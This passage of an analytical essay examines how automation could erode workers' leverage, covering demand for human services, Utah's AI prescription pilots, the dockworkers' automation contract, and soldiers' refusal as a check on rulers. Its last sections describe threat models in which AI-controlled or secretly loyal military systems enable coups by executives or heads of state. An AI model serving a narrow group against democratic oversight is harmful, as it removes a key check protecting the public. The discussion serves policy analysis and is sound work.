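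Many jobs are partly relational. In the interview with Patel, Imas described doctors who spend much of their time on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. Machines could take over that work and the medical work, but patients might still pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. To measure how much more, researchers would have to ask patients what they would pay for a visit run entirely by machines and for the same visit with a person doing one of the tasks. Imas says nobody has collected this data, so any forecast of the sector's size is partly a guess.

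### How automation could increase demand for people

Imas argues that if AI lowers the price of standardised goods, people with the same income can buy more. He expects them to spend a growing share of that income on things that involve a human, because they want only so much food or furniture. This creates jobs, since companies can't meet the demand with more machines. Something similar happened when farming became more productive. Americans eat more than they did in 1900 but spend a smaller share of their income on food. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today, as workers moved to factories and later to services.

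The argument holds only if human-provided goods and services have a high income elasticity, which means that spending on them rises faster than income. If someone's income rises by 10% and they spend 15% more on restaurant meals, the elasticity is 1.5, and restaurant meals take up a larger share of that person's budget.

Imas relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2015), which studied how workers in 39 countries moved between agriculture, manufacturing and services after the Second World War. Workers may move because relative prices change, or because people buy different things as they get richer. In a 2019 version of the paper, rising incomes accounted for over 75% of the movement that the model predicted. A 2020 revision lowered this to 73%. The economist Timo Boppart, using a different model, had found that the two causes mattered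 about equally.

On either estimate, people buy more services as they get richer. But services include banking, freight and phone calls, and most customers don't care whether a person provides these. The estimates are therefore good evidence that spending will shift towards services as incomes rise, but much weaker evidence that it will shift towards work done by humans.

Imas also reports that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and that the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He mentions Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas. These examples don't show how much people pay for human involvement itself, since diners are also paying for food and students for a qualification.

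Imas told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, that the good outcome depends on how fast the change comes. If machines replace workers faster than the workers can retrain, many could lose their incomes before the new jobs appear.

### What people will pay for a human

Imas thinks demand for human-made things will keep growing because people compare themselves with others, and such comparisons never leave everyone satisfied. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people want something more when others can't have it. When the experimenters announced that they would bar some randomly chosen people from buying a custom T-shirt, the others offered nearly 50% more for it. In another experiment, the median offer for an art print also rose by 50% when only 60 of 100 participants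 would get the chance to buy it. Imas's essay describes the effect as roughly a doubling, more than the paper reports.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints and varied how much AI had supposedly contributed to them. A human-made print was worth 44% more when it was the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-generated print was worth only 21% more. Imas later told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

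Both percentages measure the value of exclusivity, not the value of human work in general. They are better evidence of a market for handmade luxuries than of a market for human nurses, because patients don't value a nurse more when other patients can't have one.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated each occupation first for today's AI and then for an AI that would do the job better and more cheaply than people. They supported automating 30% of the occupations with today's AI and 58% with the better one. They opposed automating about 12% however good the AI was, because they thought it would be morally wrong.

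*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) rates moral objection to the use of AI in various occupations on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores include 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, 5.52 for athletes and 2.17 for file clerks. The occupations that people most wanted to protect tended to pay better and to employ more white and female workers.

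The 12% is a share of occupations, not of workers, and the survey asked what society should automate, not how much people would pay to have a human do the work. Someone may object to robot childminders and still choose one that costs a tenth as much. But Riley warns in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that people may become less comfortable with automation once it starts.

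The jump from 30% to 58% suggests that much of the preference for humans comes from a belief that humans do the job better. An experiment by Elisabeth Paulson and Kirk Bansak, described in Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs*, also suggests this. They asked 9,000 people whether a human or an algorithm should approve loans and decide which defendants to release before trial. On average, people leaned towards the human even when the two performed equally well, by 4.3 percentage points for loans and 7.6 for defendants. But among those who already believed that algorithms were better at these tasks, 54% chose the algorithm for loans and 56% for defendants.

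Experiments with real products are more useful than surveys because buyers have to give something up. *Creative destruction* (2026) compared what people would pay for games designed by humans and by AI. Buyers who didn't know the designer offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones. Buyers who knew that no human had been involved offered 6.0 cents more, a difference between the groups small enough to be due to chance. Cheap games are a poor guide to what people want from a therapist, but the experiment shows that a preference for humans can be too weak to detect when the AI's product is better.

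### Care, ministry, sport, performance and craft

Care has some of the strongest support in the survey, and employs far more people than the arts. But patients might happily leave many care tasks to a machine, such as measuring doses or changing sheets. If machines took over those tasks, carers could spend more time talking to patients, or hospitals could employ fewer carers. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much they would pay each month for different kinds of AI help. The median was $8.99 for help at work and only $2 for mental health and emotional support. People may want emotional support from a human, or they may expect to get it from AI for free.

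Clergy had the highest moral objection score on the list, but objections to machine priests don't guarantee work for human ones. Gallup found that 47% of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 2020, down from 70% in 1999. Membership fell because fewer people wanted the service, not because machines replaced clergy, and demand for other relational work could fall for the same reason.

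Sport depends even more clearly on human limits. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs that run on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Yet the 2024 human world championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million, while tournaments between chess programs attract far less money and attention. Organisers search players for hidden devices because copying a computer's moves would ruin the contest, even though it would produce better chess.

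Chess is good evidence that human work can keep its value after machines surpass it. But it also suggests that such work may support few jobs, since one match can entertain millions of viewers and only a small number of professionals make a good living from prizes. Football and tennis have the same problem on a larger scale. In an automated economy, a few stars could earn enormous sums while nearly everyone else who wanted to play for a living earned nothing.

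Musicians went through something like this when films acquired soundtracks in the late 1920s. Thousands of them had played in American cinemas during the silent era. Cinemas dismissed most of them, and audiences kept coming. People who had enjoyed a live band didn't mind a recording if the film was better. Live music survived in concert halls and clubs, where people go for the performers.

Craftspeople lost most of their work much earlier. Imas argues that this doesn't disprove his theory, because nineteenth-century households were too poor to choose a tailor-made shirt over a machine-made one. Once everyone can easily afford machine-made shirts, he expects more people to want tailor-made ones. That seems plausible for a few possessions that people care about, but habits would have to change a great deal for handmade goods to provide work for a large part of the population.

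### Whether machines would absorb the spending

Trammell doubts that demand for humans will keep up with everything else that people could buy. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he first explains how it might. Suppose a person's satisfaction, u, is

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has, and L is the amount of human-provided services. N is the most satisfaction machine-made goods could give, however many the person had. The number of machines can grow without limit, but the number of humans per person can't, so L stays at 1 in the table. Prices adjust until the last dollar spent on either goods or services gives the same satisfaction.

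| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on humans if N stays at 1 | Share of spending on humans if N grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |

If N stays at 1, people soon have so many machine-made goods that another one is almost worthless. The price of these goods then falls faster than their quantity rises, so nearly all spending goes to humans. If N grows because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make, machine-made goods keep their value and the human share falls.

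Trammell thinks history looks more like the second case. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of the American economy today, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%. With advanced AI, machines could also invent the new products.

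People also have limited time, and an hour spent with a human performer can't be spent on something else. Trammell argues that if machine-made entertainment became good enough, people would turn down live theatre even if it were free. The same could apply to a taxi ride with a human driver, or to a handmade chair that takes up the space of a more comfortable one. The argument is weaker for care, because a lonely patient may have plenty of time and want to spend it with someone.

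Imas replied that he and Trammell are asking different questions. He doesn't claim that workers' share of income will stay high, only that human-provided work will remain a substantial part of the economy. In a comment on the essay, Trammell answered that any forecast of workers' share has to include the new goods that AI will invent, which Imas's model leaves out. In the interview with Patel, Imas accepted that workers' share could fall to zero if machines produced new varieties of goods fast enough.

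Both of them cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on goods and services that take a lot of labour. But workers' share of American income fell as the country got richer, because companies found more uses for machines. So the preference Imas describes is real, but in recent decades it hasn't been strong enough to offset new technology.

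Trammell seems to have the better argument about workers' share of income, but workers could still earn good wages from a small share of a huge economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold and their share fell from 60% to 5%, their total pay would be about eight times as large.

Patel raises a different problem: money flows out of the human economy and doesn't return by itself. A musician who earns money from a teacher will spend some of it on the teacher's services and some on machine-made goods, but the machines that make those goods don't buy music. Suppose owners of capital spend $100 billion a year on human services, and the workers spend 70% of their pay on one another and 30% on machine-made goods. The workers' total income is then $100 billion divided by 0.3, or about $333 billion. If machine-made goods improve and workers spend 60% of their pay on them, their income halves. If the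 owners stop buying human services, the workers' income shrinks towards zero, however much they value one another's work.

Workers who owned shares or received state payments would get some of this money back. Otherwise the sector's size depends mainly on what the owners want. Patel points out that the richest people buy human services but keep most of their wealth invested. His example is Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but leaves nearly all of his fortune in Meta, which uses its money to build data centres. If people who invest this way come to own most of the economy, as Trammell expects the heaviest savers to do, little of its income will go to baristas and nurses.

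### Whether demand gives leverage

Relational workers could have jobs but little leverage. In 1911 domestic service was the largest occupation for women in Britain. Servants were useful to some of the country's most powerful families, but they worked alone or in small groups in separate houses, and few managed to organise. An employer could replace a servant who complained. If most customers for human services were rich owners, many relational workers might be in a similar position.

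The displaced majority would want nurses too, but would probably need the state to pay for them, as with the schools that Drago and Laine describe. If patients can't pay, a nurse's job is no more secure than that funding.

A strike also hurts customers less once machines offer an alternative. Suppose a family values a day of human childcare at $200 and pays $60 for it, a net gain of $140. If no machine can do the job, the family loses that $140 each day of a strike. Now suppose a machine can do the job for $20 a day, but the family values machine care at only $150 because it would rather have a person. The machine gives the family a net gain of $130, so a strike leaves it only $10 a day worse off. It still prefers the human carer, but the carer can't charge more than $70 without losing the job.

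This example treats childcare only as something parents enjoy having. Today, a childcare strike can also stop parents from going to work, which hurts their employers and puts pressure on the government. If parents no longer had jobs, most of that pressure would disappear.

Strikes by nurses and musicians show how much workers' leverage depends on whether customers can wait. In January 2023 about 7,000 nurses at two large New York City hospitals went on strike. The hospitals postponed operations and sent some patients elsewhere, and after three days the nurses won commitments on staffing. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Morris Kleiner studied nurses' strikes in New York State from 1984 to 2004 and found that patients admitted during a strike were about 18% more likely to die in hospital. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than those that didn't.

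The musicians of the Detroit Symphony Orchestra went on strike in October 2010 and returned six months later with a pay cut of more than a fifth. The strike put nobody's life at risk, and music lovers could listen to recordings or go to other concerts. Orchestras also tend to earn less from tickets than their concerts cost, so cancelling performances can save them money for a while.

Musicians did better when they targeted an industry that needed a steady supply of new work. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, because records and jukeboxes were taking their jobs. Record companies sold old recordings and hired singers, who weren't in the union, to perform without instruments. But they also wanted new songs, and by November 1944 all the major companies had agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians for free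 public concerts. The strike worked only because the companies still needed musicians to make the records.

Nurses have a more powerful threat because their strikes can harm patients, but this also makes them reluctant to strike in many cases. The economist Nancy Folbre calls care workers "prisoners of love" because they become attached to the people they look after and find it hard to abandon them. Britain's main nursing union, the Royal College of Nursing, had a rule against strikes until 1995 and held its first one only in 2019, in Northern Ireland. When its members went on strike across much of the country in 2022, they kept services such as chemotherapy and dialysis running, which protected patients but also allowed the government to hold out for longer.

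Under near-universal automation, machines would keep patients alive during a nurses' strike, and patients would lose only human company. They might miss it badly, but a hospital could withstand the strike for months. Nurses might feel freer to strike if nobody would die, but they would have less leverage.

Relational workers would keep more leverage where customers see the machine's version as worthless, as many believers might if a robot offered to hear confession. Even then, customers may be able to wait. In 1208 Pope Innocent III ordered the clergy in England to stop most church services because of a dispute with King John over who should be archbishop of Canterbury. People went without Mass or burial in consecrated ground, though most believed their salvation depended on the church. John seized the clergy's property and gave in only in 1213, when the king of France was preparing to invade.

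## Jobs that law or contract reserves for humans

The law may require a doctor to renew a prescription even when the patient doesn't mind whether a doctor or a machine does it. Rules like this give workers leverage even where customers have no preference for a human, but others can withdraw that leverage by changing the rules.

### What the rules make people do

Four kinds of rule reserve work for humans. Some professions, such as medicine and law, require a licence that only a person can hold. Only a person can serve as a judge or legislator. Other rules let a machine do the work but require a person to oversee it, and some union contracts stop employers from automating certain jobs. Workers get much more leverage from a rule that requires a person to make the decision than from one that only requires a person to sign off on it.

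A licensing rule can give a doctor control over a decision or only require the doctor's signature. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) describes what a doctor should do before renewing a prescription, including adjusting the dose, looking for side effects and new drug interactions, and making sure the medicine still works. A doctor who does all this controls the outcome. If a company handles 100,000 renewals a year and a doctor spends five minutes on each, the work takes about 8,300 hours, or four or five full-time doctors. If software decides and a doctor checks one renewal in ten, the company needs only about half of one full-time doctor's hours. Every prescription might still carry a doctor's name, but the company could easily replace a doctor who refused to sign.

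Judges and legislators have more control because their decisions have legal force, but they can still let a machine do the reasoning. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. One councillor revealed this only after the vote. The others had been free to reject the law, but they didn't know a machine had written it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. This gives people formal control, but they are often bad at using it. The policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. In a 2024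 study, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors a set of diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. If overseers make the results worse, safety is no longer a good reason to keep them.

The EU's rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to 16 months for most of these systems.

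An overseer can also take the blame despite having little control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber's need for a person in the seat gave the driver no say in how the car worked.

The *Master Contract* between USMX, an alliance of port employers, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union, sets stricter rules for container ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts. It lets people operate new yard cranes remotely, but the operator must control the cargo's movement to and from ships and trucks. Each crane must have its own operator whenever the port is serving ships and trucks at the same time, whereas one person could watch twenty cranes if the contract required only supervision.

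### Why a rule needs defenders

The main objection to relying on rules that reserve jobs for humans is that workers need some other leverage to defend them. As machines get cheaper and better, a rule that requires a human costs employers and customers more, so they press whoever can change it. Workers can resist if they or their allies can punish those who change the rule, for example by striking or by voting out the politicians responsible.

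Firemen on American railways, who had tended the fires of steam engines, could protect their jobs only for a time. Under a 1937 agreement, railways kept firemen on many diesel locomotives, although a diesel has no fire to tend. In 1963 Congress forced the dispute over these jobs into arbitration to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let the railways eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The agreement had protected the firemen for 26 years, most of a career, but it failed once the government was willing to stop them from striking over it.

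Rules that reserve jobs for certain workers can last a long time because those workers have a strong reason to lobby for them, while each customer loses only a little. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. Near-universal automation would make such rules harder to keep. If a machine could do the same job for a tenth of the price, the rules would cost customers much more, and people without wages would find it especially hard to pay.

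### Utah's prescription pilots

American law has restricted prescribing to licensed professionals for over a century. But in 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for companies testing AI if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The office could therefore let software renew prescriptions without a separate vote by the legislature.

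Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first pilot, which opened to patients in January 2026. A patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers questions from an AI service called Doctronic and pays $4. Company doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the software handles requests without a doctor unless its own rules require one, though the state also requires random checks.

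The medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it, and the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that doctors were still checking every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board, and the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged strong safeguards, but the pilot continued.

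The doctors may have won some smaller changes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first stage originally ended after 250 renewals in total but now requires 250 for each group of medicines. The office also removed two drugs from the list. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals before the state approves them.

Utah then let software issue first prescriptions as well. Its pilot with Nolla Health covers only topical acne treatments for adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage of 500 patients, a doctor reviews the prescriptions after the software has issued them. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample. The pilot is due to end in October 2027.

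State officials say that automatic renewals could cut costs, keep people from running out of medicine and help rural areas with too few doctors (Fortune, 2026). Doctors reply that a renewal is also a chance to notice that a patient's condition has changed. Some medicines on Doctronic's list are safe only with regular blood tests, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the software can access the results.

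The same researchers worry about accountability. If a doctor makes a mistake, the patient can complain to a licensing board about a named person. With Doctronic, responsibility is spread across the developer, a doctor who checked earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Utah addresses this by having every prescription issued under a human doctor's licence and requiring the company to carry malpractice insurance or cover claims itself. Patients therefore have someone to sue, but the named doctor may not have looked at their case.

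Between January and September 2026, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to figures from the radio station KUER cited by Nonalgorithmic. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no harm to patients. But in 13 cases that raised safety concerns, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI's decision.

Checking in stages can also miss rare mistakes. In another Utah pilot, for psychiatric medicines, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing none in 1,250 checked renewals is 0.999^1250, or about 29%. It would make about a thousand such mistakes in a million renewals. This might still be better than human doctors, but to know, the state would have to measure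 how often doctors make the same mistakes.

Doctors have a lot of leverage because a country can't manage without them. But few would refuse to treat patients over a $4 renewal service, and patients would blame them if they did. A state can therefore take over a profession's work in steps, each too small to justify a serious fight.

Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in mid-November. The state can extend a pilot for up to two more years, but the pilot would then need a permanent rule change to continue. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Federal law might still limit these state efforts, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't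 plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Drivers, therapists and train crews

California's order against the robotaxi company Waymo restricts driverless cars for safety reasons and doesn't reserve driving work for humans. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into construction zones. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. The restriction lasts only until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, so it gives drivers no claim to the work once the cars are safe enough.

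Truck drivers in California have tried and failed to secure their jobs by law. In 2023 and 2024, the state's legislature passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. The law can't stop people from taking their troubles to a general chatbot. Illinois may also have difficulty defending the law, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

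Rules on train crews have changed with the party in power. Federal regulators proposed requiring at least two people on most trains in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a two-person rule in April 2024. Unions argue that a second person can help in an emergency and notice what a tired driver misses. Railways object to the cost, and in 2019 the regulator said it had no reliable evidence that one-person crews were less safe. Rail workers could once have settled the matter by striking, but Congress imposed a contract on them in December 2022 to prevent a strike over pay and sick leave.

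### Why the dockworkers succeeded

The dockworkers won their protection by shutting down ports from Maine to Texas in a three-day strike in October 2024. The employers agreed to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, and the strike ended with automation still unresolved. The two sides reached an agreement on automation in January 2025, a week before the union could have gone on strike again, and nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, according to gCaptain.

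JPMorgan estimated that the strike would cost the American economy about $4 billion a day, some of which it would recover later. The press reported around 45,000 strikers, which works out to roughly $90,000 a day per striker. A worker earning $39 an hour gave up $312 in basic pay for each eight-hour day on strike.

Satisfying a small group also costs little. The contract covers 24,000 container workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. Paying each an extra $24 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would cost about $1.2 billion, less than the estimated damage from eight hours of the strike. Importers and exporters would have borne most of that damage, but they are the port employers' customers.

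Ports are a chokepoint, and the union had organised all the major ones along the coast, so a shipping company couldn't avoid the strike by sending its goods to the next harbour. President Biden also let the strike go ahead, a month before a presidential election, when he could have asked a court to suspend it for 80 days. That December, Donald Trump met the union's leaders and issued a strong statement against port automation, The Maritime Executive reports. Rail workers could also have stopped a large part of the country's trade, but in 2022 the president and Congress blocked their strike.

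### Whether the dockworkers' gain will last

The contract only partly protects the dockworkers' jobs. It prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal with a small staff might comply. Employers can introduce other technology if they agree on staffing with the union. If they can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision, so the union can delay new technology but can't always block it. Fortune (2025) reports that ports must hire new workers when they add technology, but that requirement doesn't guarantee as many jobs as the technology removes.

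A terminal that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is the basic pay of about 34 full-time workers at the current top rate of $54 an hour, so a terminal that could replace a hundred people might prefer to pay. The union is better protected by its right to stop work if a terminal refuses to acknowledge a violation.

All of these terms expire on 30 September 2030. The union's position in the next negotiation will depend on how much the ports still need its members. The contract helps preserve that need, which a pay rise would not, by prohibiting remote operation of the cranes that load and unload ships. Until it expires, people will have to be at the port to run the cranes, and they will be able to stop them. Without the ban, employers could have spent the contract's six years automating the cranes and then kept ships moving through a strike.

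Dockworkers are less threatened by ports abroad than factory workers are by factories abroad, because a container bound for New Jersey can't land in Rotterdam instead. It could go through Canada, Mexico or the US West Coast, but that adds a long and expensive journey by land. Employers complain that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025), but the gain from automation is uncertain. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Under near-universal automation, though, self-driving trucks would probably make the detour cheaper, and better machines would probably make automated ports faster.

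The union has lost this kind of struggle before but won favorable terms. Shipping containers eliminated most of the work of loading loose cargo by hand. Since 1960 employers have paid the union's funds a dollar for each ton of container cargo that its members don't pack or unpack. They later added further payments, and the money goes to annual bonuses and health care. New York had more than 30,000 dockworkers in the 1950s and has only a few thousand today. Those who stayed shared in the savings, but the payments did nothing for people who would otherwise have become dockworkers.

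## Soldiers and police

Governments rely on police and soldiers to enforce laws, and these workers can refuse. Congress was able to end the 2022 rail dispute by passing a law because rail workers expected the government to enforce it. A government can send police or troops against strikers in any other industry, but if the police and troops all refuse, it has nobody else to send.

The claim that soldiers and police are the last workers a ruler has to keep content rests on their ability to refuse an order, or to obey so slowly that it fails. At a critical moment, enough refusals can bring down a government. A ruler who no longer needed teachers or factory workers would therefore still need soldiers, who belong to the winning coalition regardless of election law.

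The leverage of soldiers and police depends on how many of them refuse to serve. In 1919 about three-quarters of Boston's police went on strike, but Governor Calvin Coolidge sent in the State Guard, and the city hired a new police force instead of taking back the strikers.

### When troops refuse and when they fire

The main evidence that refusal by soldiers and police matters comes from mass protest. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counted defections only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Nonviolent campaigns with such defections were 46 times more likely to succeed than those without.

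That figure is a ratio of odds, which is easy to misread. If campaigns without defections succeed once for every two failures, their chance of success is 33%. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 23 successes for every failure, or a 96% chance. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

Defections occurred in only about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns, so campaigns could also win without them. Some defections may have resulted from success, because soldiers may abandon a government they can see is about to fall. The data contain one observation per campaign, from its peak year, and don't show whether defections or success came first. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causes and that their list omits campaigns crushed at the start.

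Whether peaceful protest makes soldiers refuse is less clear. Stephan and Chenoweth expected it to, but the effect in their data wasn't statistically significant. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence "limited and mixed", partly because earlier researchers treated all kinds of disloyalty as one. They found that soldiers facing nonviolent campaigns more often shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while soldiers facing violent campaigns more often desert or change sides. Shirking can be all a crowd needs, because a ruler depends on soldiers to act against it. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, therefore count shirking as defection.

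In the Philippines, troops refused to attack a crowd protecting rebel officers. President Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won the election of February 1986, but election monitors disagreed. A group of officers had been planning to attack his palace. When Marcos discovered the plot, they and the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, barricaded themselves in two military camps, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, joined them. The archbishop of Manila asked people to support the rebels, and hundreds of thousands, including nuns, stood between them and Marcos's tanks. The tank crews turned back, and soldiers mutinied across the country. The United States made clear that its aid would stop, and Marcos left the palace on 25 February.

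In Burma, hundreds of thousands of people joined a general strike against the military government on 8 August 1988. Soldiers fired on them with automatic weapons and killed more than 1,000 in three days. Several hundred members of the air force later joined the protests, but the rest of the armed forces stayed loyal. In September the army reimposed martial law and shot more protesters. It allowed an election in 1990, lost it badly and ignored the result.

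The Philippines and Burma both had huge crowds, so crowd size alone doesn't explain the difference. The Philippine army had split before the crowds arrived, and its rebels had a rival president to support. Burma's army had dominated the country's politics and economy since 1962, and Stephan and Chenoweth argue that the opposition gave soldiers no reason to think they would gain by disobeying.

Rulers can make soldiers less likely to refuse orders. *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* (Tófalvi, 2013) proposes that autocrats buy the army's loyalty with money and a privileged position, and recruit soldiers in ways that keep them distant from society. Rulers can also divide the work among several specialised forces. According to Peace Science Digest, a study by Christoph Dworschak found that the likelihood of defection in an average country was 76% with minimally specialised forces and 14%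 with moderately specialised ones. Rulers could therefore weaken this check long before robots could replace soldiers, but they would still depend on people who expect to be paid well.

### Why officers watch one another

Soldiers can also remove a ruler. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup's success depends on coordination among the security forces. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers outside the plot often can't tell who is winning, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Each has to guess what the others will do. Sutton, a strategic analyst who reviewed the book, notes that Singh used a cross-national dataset and many interviews with coup participants and bystanders in Ghana.

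Suppose an officer loses 100 points for ending up on the losing side and another 10 for supporting a coup they think is wrong. If they believe the coup will succeed with probability p, their expected loss is 100(1 − p) + 10 from supporting it and 100p from opposing it. Supporting it gives the smaller expected loss once p exceeds 0.55, so the officer will support a coup they think is wrong if its chances look slightly better than even.

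Anyone who can quickly change these expectations may decide the outcome. In February 1981, armed men led by Spanish officers seized the parliament in Madrid and held its members hostage. King Juan Carlos appeared on television that night in military uniform and ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution. Every officer now knew that the others had heard the same order, and the coup collapsed the next day.

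If expectations matter this much, a coup needs few soldiers. Capozza's *When Coups Win* presents a model in which success depends on arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra numbers add nothing. About half of coups succeed. The model may also explain why a large crowd can't do what a small group of officers can, since the crowd usually has neither arms nor command.

### How robotic forces would weaken the check

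Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which security forces restrain a government. A government can't do too much harm to its forces, or to the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. The first restraint would matter most to the displaced majority, since many soldiers would have parents and siblings in it. Replacing soldiers with robots would remove those family ties. If AI surveillance let governments stop protests before they grew, the remaining human soldiers would less often face the kind of crowd that soldiers have refused to shoot.

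*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers who would control such machines. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey them personally. The head of an AI company might secretly have it trained to serve them instead. A few officials or executives might have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to take over existing forces or build new ones.

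They think this could happen even in established democracies. Coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines made up enough of the force, that expectation would no longer prevent a coup. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and weapons design, and most of their argument also depends on robots that can fully replace soldiers.

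However, a ruler wouldn't have to replace the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out. In the earlier example, officers who disliked a coup and gave it a 40% chance of success would oppose it. If a small robotic force that everyone expected to obey the ruler raised their estimate to 60%, the same officers would do better to go along. The coup could then succeed even if the robots couldn't defeat the army, provided most officers expected their colleagues to stay in barracks.

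Governing a country is harder than seizing its capital, and coup leaders have usually needed people to go back to work afterwards. A ruler with AI workers wouldn't need them to, and Forethought argues that such a ruler could replace even the officers who had helped with the coup. So soldiers' ability to refuse orders and other people's leverage from their work support each other. If workers lost that leverage, a small armed force would be more useful to a coup leader.

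Soldiers also may not be the last workers a ruler needs. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect an arms race to push military leaders to replace human operators with AI. Armies also buy equipment at prices few hospitals or building firms could pay, so governments might automate soldiers before businesses automate nurses or electricians.

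### How far replacement had gone by late 2026

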